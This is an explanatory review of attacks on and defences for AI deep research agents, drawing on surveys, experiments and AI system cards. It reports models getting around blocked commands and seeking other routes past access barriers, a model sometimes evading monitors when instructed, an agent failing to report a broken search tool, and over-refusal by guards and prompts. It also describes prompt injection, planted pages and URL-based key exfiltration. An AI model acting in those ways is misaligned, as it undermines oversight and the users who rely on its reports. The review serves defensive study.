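Deep research agents plan an investigation, run searches, which can number in the tens or hundreds, and write a long report with citations. A bad page can affect the agent's later queries as well as its conclusions. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences on these agents and related search systems. By their count, 14 evaluated a defence, but only five were mainly about proposing one. Almost none tested a defence against an attacker who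 knew about it and adapted to it.

The counts are approximate. The survey lists no tested defence for Yang and colleagues, although their 2026 paper includes the activation penalty. It also classes Zhan and colleagues' tests as live web searches, but they used a stored copy of Wikipedia.

Nine of the 34 studies concern deep research systems, and five of those evaluated a defence. One of the five deals with invented references and another with private information that leaks through queries. The other three are closer to the problem of harmful or misleading content:

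- **WARP** studied small edits to pages that agents already retrieve often, such as forum threads. Simple checks for unusual text could not reliably detect the edits.
- **FORGE** studied pages that steer an agent's later searches. Keeping follow-up queries close to the user's original question lowered the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3%, in a test with only ten questions.
- **DeepResearchGuard** put checks at four stages of the agent's work.

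#### Four defences against misleading product research

Luo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents searched a closed collection of pages and recommended a product. The products were fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of them, and one product in each category was clearly the best. The agents planned their queries, searched in three rounds and wrote a short report.

Pages that simply praised the attacker's product had little effect, and adding a hidden instruction also had little effect. A subtler attack used an invented measure of quality on which the product did well. With this attack, agents across three models recommended the product in 16% of runs when the collection had many genuine pages on the subject, and in 28% when it had few.

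The team tried four defences:

- **Injection detection** discards pages that contain instructions to an AI.
- **Query anchoring** drops follow-up queries that differ too much from the original question. It is a query filter that checks relevance instead of harm.
- **A verification prompt** tells the agent to compare sources and distrust claims that only a few of them make.
- **Provenance tagging** labels pages that the agent found by searching for a term that only one site had mentioned, and tells the agent not to base its conclusion on them alone.

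The table combines two models, with 160 runs behind each figure.

| Defence | Best product chosen, no attack | Attacker's product chosen, hidden instruction | Attacker's product chosen, invented measure | Best product chosen, invented measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 3.1% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Injection detection | 100.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Query anchoring | 100.0% | 1.9% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
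| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 100.0% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

Injection detection caught every page with a hidden instruction, but it couldn't detect the subtler attack, which used no hidden instructions. It also increased the number of tokens per run by about 69%. Query anchoring blocked 39% of the searches for the invented measure, along with 9% of normal follow-up queries. This didn't change how often the attack succeeded, partly because the attacker's pages often appeared in the first round of results.

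The verification prompt more than halved the attack's success rate. But it also made the agents choose the best product less often, even without an attack, because they more often recommended nothing. A user might prefer no recommendation to a bad one, but the prompt mostly made the agents more reluctant to decide rather than better at judging evidence.

Provenance tagging kept the agents' recommendations accurate when there was no attack, but its benefit was small. An attacker could largely get around the tagging by mentioning the invented measure on a second site. When the attacker did this, tagging lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

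The collection was tiny compared with the web, and its search engine was much simpler than a commercial one, so the exact rates may not apply to real products. The experiment still shows that a filter's success depends on what makes a page misleading, since the same detector stopped every hidden instruction and none of the invented measures.

### Guardrails at every stage of a long task

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built DeepResearchGuard, the most complete set of checks that the survey lists for a deep research agent. It uses a language model to check four things:

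- **The request.** The guard assigns a category and a severity from 1 to 3. Severity 3 ends the task, while lower severities lead to a rewrite.
- **The research plan.** The guard looks for unsafe steps and for poor ways of dividing up the question. It can edit the plan or ask for a new one.
- **The references.** The guard scores each page for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, and flags malicious pages.
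- **The report.** The guard removes unsafe passages or blocks the whole report.

Each guard also looks up similar past cases and refers the decision to a person when its confidence is low. The reference guard gives malicious pages a warning label and the lowest possible score, but still passes them to the model that writes the report.

The team tested the system on 828 requests, including harmful ones from existing safety collections, harmless ones and badly formatted ones. The defence success rate is how often the system stops unsafe content, and the over-refusal rate is how often it refuses harmless requests.

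| Model running the agent | Defence success, no guards | Defence success, with guards | Over-refusal, no guards | Over-refusal, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 15.7% | 6.2% |

The guards raised defence success by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Over-refusal fell for four of the five models, perhaps because the guards rewrite many doubtful requests instead of rejecting them. But even the best guarded system in this comparison failed about 39% of the time.

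Most of the improvement came from checking the request. When the team added the guards one at a time to the o4-mini agent, the request guard raised defence success by 12.7 points, the plan guard by 3.4, the reference guard by 1.7 and the report guard by 3.6. These figures depend partly on the order of the guards, since a later guard can catch only what the earlier ones missed.

The test also provides little evidence of the reference guard's value, because the benchmark varies the requests but takes its pages from ordinary web searches. It mainly tests how the system handles harmful or faulty requests, and can't measure how well the whole system would protect an honest user from a planted page.

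The reference guard missed most bad references when tested alone. GPT-5 had the highest detection rate, at 33% to 35% depending on the measure, while o4-mini, which ran the guards in the main tests, detected only 11% to 12%. Switching all the guards from o4-mini to GPT-5 raised overall defence success from 53.7% to 62.5% and lowered over-refusal from 6.5% to 5.9%.

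## What developers report about protections in deployed search products

Companies that sell search agents also combine several protections, which they describe in technical documentation and in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a launch. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a cited report. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a later product that adds a browser the model can operate and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model that OpenAI had broadly released by September 2026. Anthropic's *Web search tool* is documentation for developers who want to let Claude search.

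The weakest evidence for these protections is a description without figures. A test of the whole product with every protection on is stronger because it measures how often harm still gets through. The strongest is a comparison of the product with and without one protection, because it measures what that protection contributes.

The next table shows where the main protections act.

| Protection | Product | Where it acts |
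|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Deep research, ChatGPT agent, Astra | Everything the model writes, including queries |
| Biology monitor | ChatGPT agent | The user's messages, tool calls and the final answer |
| Limit on searches | Claude's search tool | When the model tries to search again |
| Domain lists | Claude's search tool | The search results |
| Code that filters results | Claude's search tool | Before the results enter the context |
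| Limits on web addresses | Deep research, ChatGPT agent | When the model tries to open a page |
| Misuse monitors and activation classifiers | Astra | Prompts, and text as the model writes it |
| Output classifiers and filters | Deep research | The answer |
| Account reviews and bans | ChatGPT agent | Across conversations |

### Search limits, domain lists and blocked addresses

Developers who use Claude's search tool can limit the number of searches in a turn. If Claude goes over the limit, it gets an error instead of results. Developers can also list domains to allow or domains to exclude, but not both. Versions of the tool from February 2026 onwards let Claude write code that keeps only the relevant parts of the results, which saves tokens.

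All of these settings are optional. Anthropic's page describes no check for harmful queries and gives no safety figures, so it is evidence of the weakest grade. It also doesn't cover Claude's training to refuse harmful requests.

A search limit low enough to interrupt harmful search cascades would also make ordinary research impossible. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. The harmful cascades that Yang and colleagues observed were usually just as short. The SafeSearch benchmark suggests that a low limit could also leave honest users more exposed to a single bad page.

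The limit isn't available in Managed Agents, another way to run Claude, where search is on by default. When a turn spans several requests, the limit also doesn't count searches that Claude ran through its filtering code in earlier requests.

Domain lists could work well for narrow products. If a hospital's assistant can search only the hospital's own guidelines, it will find little about making bombs. A broad list of reputable sites would help less, because even Wikipedia contains the answers to many harmful questions. Keeping only the relevant parts of a page is unlikely to help, since doing so barely reduced harm in AgentREVEAL.

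OpenAI limits which pages its agents can open. Deep research cannot construct web addresses freely or visit arbitrary ones. OpenAI explains that an attacker's page might otherwise get the agent to open an address containing a user's secret key, which would send the key to the attacker. The restriction protects honest users but doesn't stop harmful queries.

ChatGPT agent cannot open certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, and at launch its terminal could download only images and some datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful pages the website restriction blocks or how often it blocks useful ones.

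### Monitors that read queries, reasoning and answers

ChatGPT agent has a monitor for biological threats. A fast classifier flags text about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the flagged text belongs to a dangerous category. The monitor covers all of the product's traffic and scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final answer.

A search query is presumably one of those tool calls, so the monitor is the closest thing in these products to a query filter, though only for biology. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the agent can continue after the monitor flags a query. It does report how well the trained model and each part of the monitor performed alone:

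| Part tested | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Trained model | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Biology classifier | Examples representing real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology content; 73.7% of flags correct |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including jailbreaks an earlier version missed | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content; 64.7% of flags correct |

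These figures fall between the grades. They measure each part by itself, but not how much more harm the product would do without it.

If the monitor's two steps made independent errors, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous content (0.960 × 0.838). The trained model gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the experts' prompts, so as a rough estimate, about 2.4% of those prompts would produce unsafe content that the monitor missed. The real figure could be higher, because a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the monitor, or lower, because the reasoning monitor's test set was deliberately hard.

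The monitor can also act slightly late. OpenAI acknowledges that users may briefly see dangerous information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or actions, even when the monitor blocks the final answer.

#### Newer monitors for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's monitors check prompts and generated text for misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Astra also has activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations during generation, much like the probes in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. If Astra's classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check runs.

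Another monitor checks whether Astra is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission. It examines the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. This might help when a planted web page has misled the agent, but it isn't designed to stop users who want something harmful.

OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step. Its coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model, since some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check these requests but can't pause the run automatically or link them into a complete run, so a series of related actions would be harder to recognise.

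FAR.AI, an AI safety research group that tested ChatGPT agent, warned that the agent's protections depended heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI now reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

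Those results concern sabotage and deliberate underperformance by the model, so they may not apply to harmful requests from users. A monitor that checks the queries and the answer would still have evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

### Tests of whole products with search on

Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs tried to get dangerous biological help from an early version of ChatGPT agent. The model's training and early monitors were active, and every conversation used tools such as web browsing. The testers submitted 179 results and considered 110 of them unsafe. Sixteen of the results exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these before launch or decided after manual review that its rules allowed the content.

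Skilled people could get past the early protections with search on, but we can't calculate a failure rate from these numbers because testers chose which conversations to submit. The testers also reported 25 cases where the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some layers of defence but not all. The UK's AI Security Institute had more help, including OpenAI's policy text and its monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds of testing, mostly on earlier systems, the institute found seven universal attacks, each a single method that works across many harmful requests. All seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it patched them but doesn't give results from a retest.

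Another test measured how useful the protected product was to beginners. People without a background in biosafety took timed quizzes about producing the toxin abrin or the bacterium that causes anthrax. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
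| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI compared the agent with ordinary search engines and found no large benefit, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, but a smaller one remains possible. The comparison is useful because it shows what the agent adds to information people can already look up. No participants used the agent without its protections, so the result doesn't show whether refusals kept scores down or the agent wasn't much help with these questions.

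Tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggest that search could aid misuse if the protections failed. SecureBio tested a version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training on ten difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, which makes the gap look larger than it would on typical questions.

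OpenAI compared deep research with other models, all with browsing enabled, on risky advice such as help with planning an attack. Testers ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons, but safer than o3-mini in only 45.4%. In an automated test built from the same conversations, deep research responded safely 67% of the time. The testers had written the prompts to cause unsafe behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often the model fails in everyday use. In separate testing, deep research found social media and communication channels for a group with a history of promoting violence.

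Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, tested Astra against malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, rather than against harmful requests. It used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code and operate tools and computers. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Comparisons with and without protections

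OpenAI's cards contain some comparisons of the strongest kind. The first four rows below compare the released deep research model with versions that lacked safety measures. The last two compare models with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions to get the user's approval before actions such as purchases.

| Measure | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research: successful text prompt injections | 30 of 986 | 1 of 985 |
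| Deep research: successful injections in tests with images | 18 of 161 | 1 of 181 |
| Deep research: personal-data rules followed, 55 hand-written prompts | 69% | 96% |
| Deep research: personal-data rules followed, 200 synthetic prompts | 78% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The injection counts combine five kinds of attack, such as making the agent advertise a website. The improvement probably comes from training, because the unprotected model was trained differently, without the additional safety training. None of the attacks tried to leak data, so the test provides no evidence about the limit on web addresses.

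The personal-data tests are closer to harmful searching, because someone could use an agent to find a private person's home address. The protections clearly helped, but it isn't clear which one was responsible, because OpenAI lists both training and a blocklist for this risk and describes the unprotected version only as "rails free". OpenAI also doesn't say what the blocklist contains.

Safety training also had a large effect on questions about creating biological threats. Without it, deep research scored above 20% in all five question categories, even with browsing off. The trained versions reliably refused and scored zero on the physical steps. These results are strong evidence that refusal training works on direct questions, but they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks or the value of any search filter.

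The confirmation policy provides the clearest comparison of results with and without one layer of protection. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes by 10.8 percentage points, but Astra's by only 0.4, because Astra already caused few of them. A layer's benefit therefore depends on the model, so developers can't assume that a filter will help the next model as much as it helped the one they tested.

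OpenAI also measured how much its cybersecurity safeguards restrict legitimate work, though not on search tasks. Daybreak Blue, a less restricted form of access for authorised defenders, raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involve writing a working demonstration of a security flaw, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorised attack exercises.

### What an agent does after a block

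The experiments with Search Block did not establish how an agent responds when a filter blocks its query. OpenAI tested a similar situation in Codex, its coding product, where a second model called Auto-review can block unsafe commands. The blocked agent receives an instruction not to try anything substantially similar.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, where the agent met a barrier in its environment such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The higher rates suggest that a query filter should tell the agent why it blocked a search instead of returning a generic error, although the two tests also used different tasks.

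Both tests involved ordinary work and ran without the wider set of product safeguards. They don't show how the agent would respond if a user told it to keep trying a harmful search.

A filter could also return nothing, which an agent might mistake for a broken search tool. OpenAI gave models tasks that needed search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message about ten times as often as Astra. An agent that doesn't report a failed search could answer from memory while the user assumes it checked the web.

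### What developers can measure that laboratories cannot

Most of the experiments on search agents used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but developers can test much stronger ones. In tests without its monitors, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, compared with 1.1% for Sol. A monitor would have far fewer unsafe responses to catch from a model like Astra than from the small Qwen agents.

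Developers can also draw test prompts from real conversations. OpenAI does this for Astra but selects hard cases, so the error rates don't describe normal use. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI notes that the results in its cards come from offline tests unless it states otherwise. Real conversations make the test prompts more realistic, but offline results don't measure how often harmful searches succeed in OpenAI's products.

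Testing a complete product can show how its layers work together. FAR.AI, for example, found partial vulnerabilities, where some layers failed and others held. To measure how much one layer contributes, the developer must repeat the test without it. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison for ChatGPT agent's biology monitor, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful answers the monitor prevents beyond those the model would refuse anyway.

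Independent checking is also limited. The results above from three outside organisations, FAR.AI, the AI Security Institute and SecureBio, are OpenAI's summaries of their work. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an outside catalogue hosted at MIT, refers readers to OpenAI's own card for the product's safety measures. AgentREVEAL tested commercial models independently, but mainly on pages chosen in advance, so it doesn't measure how well the companies' own search products block harmful queries.
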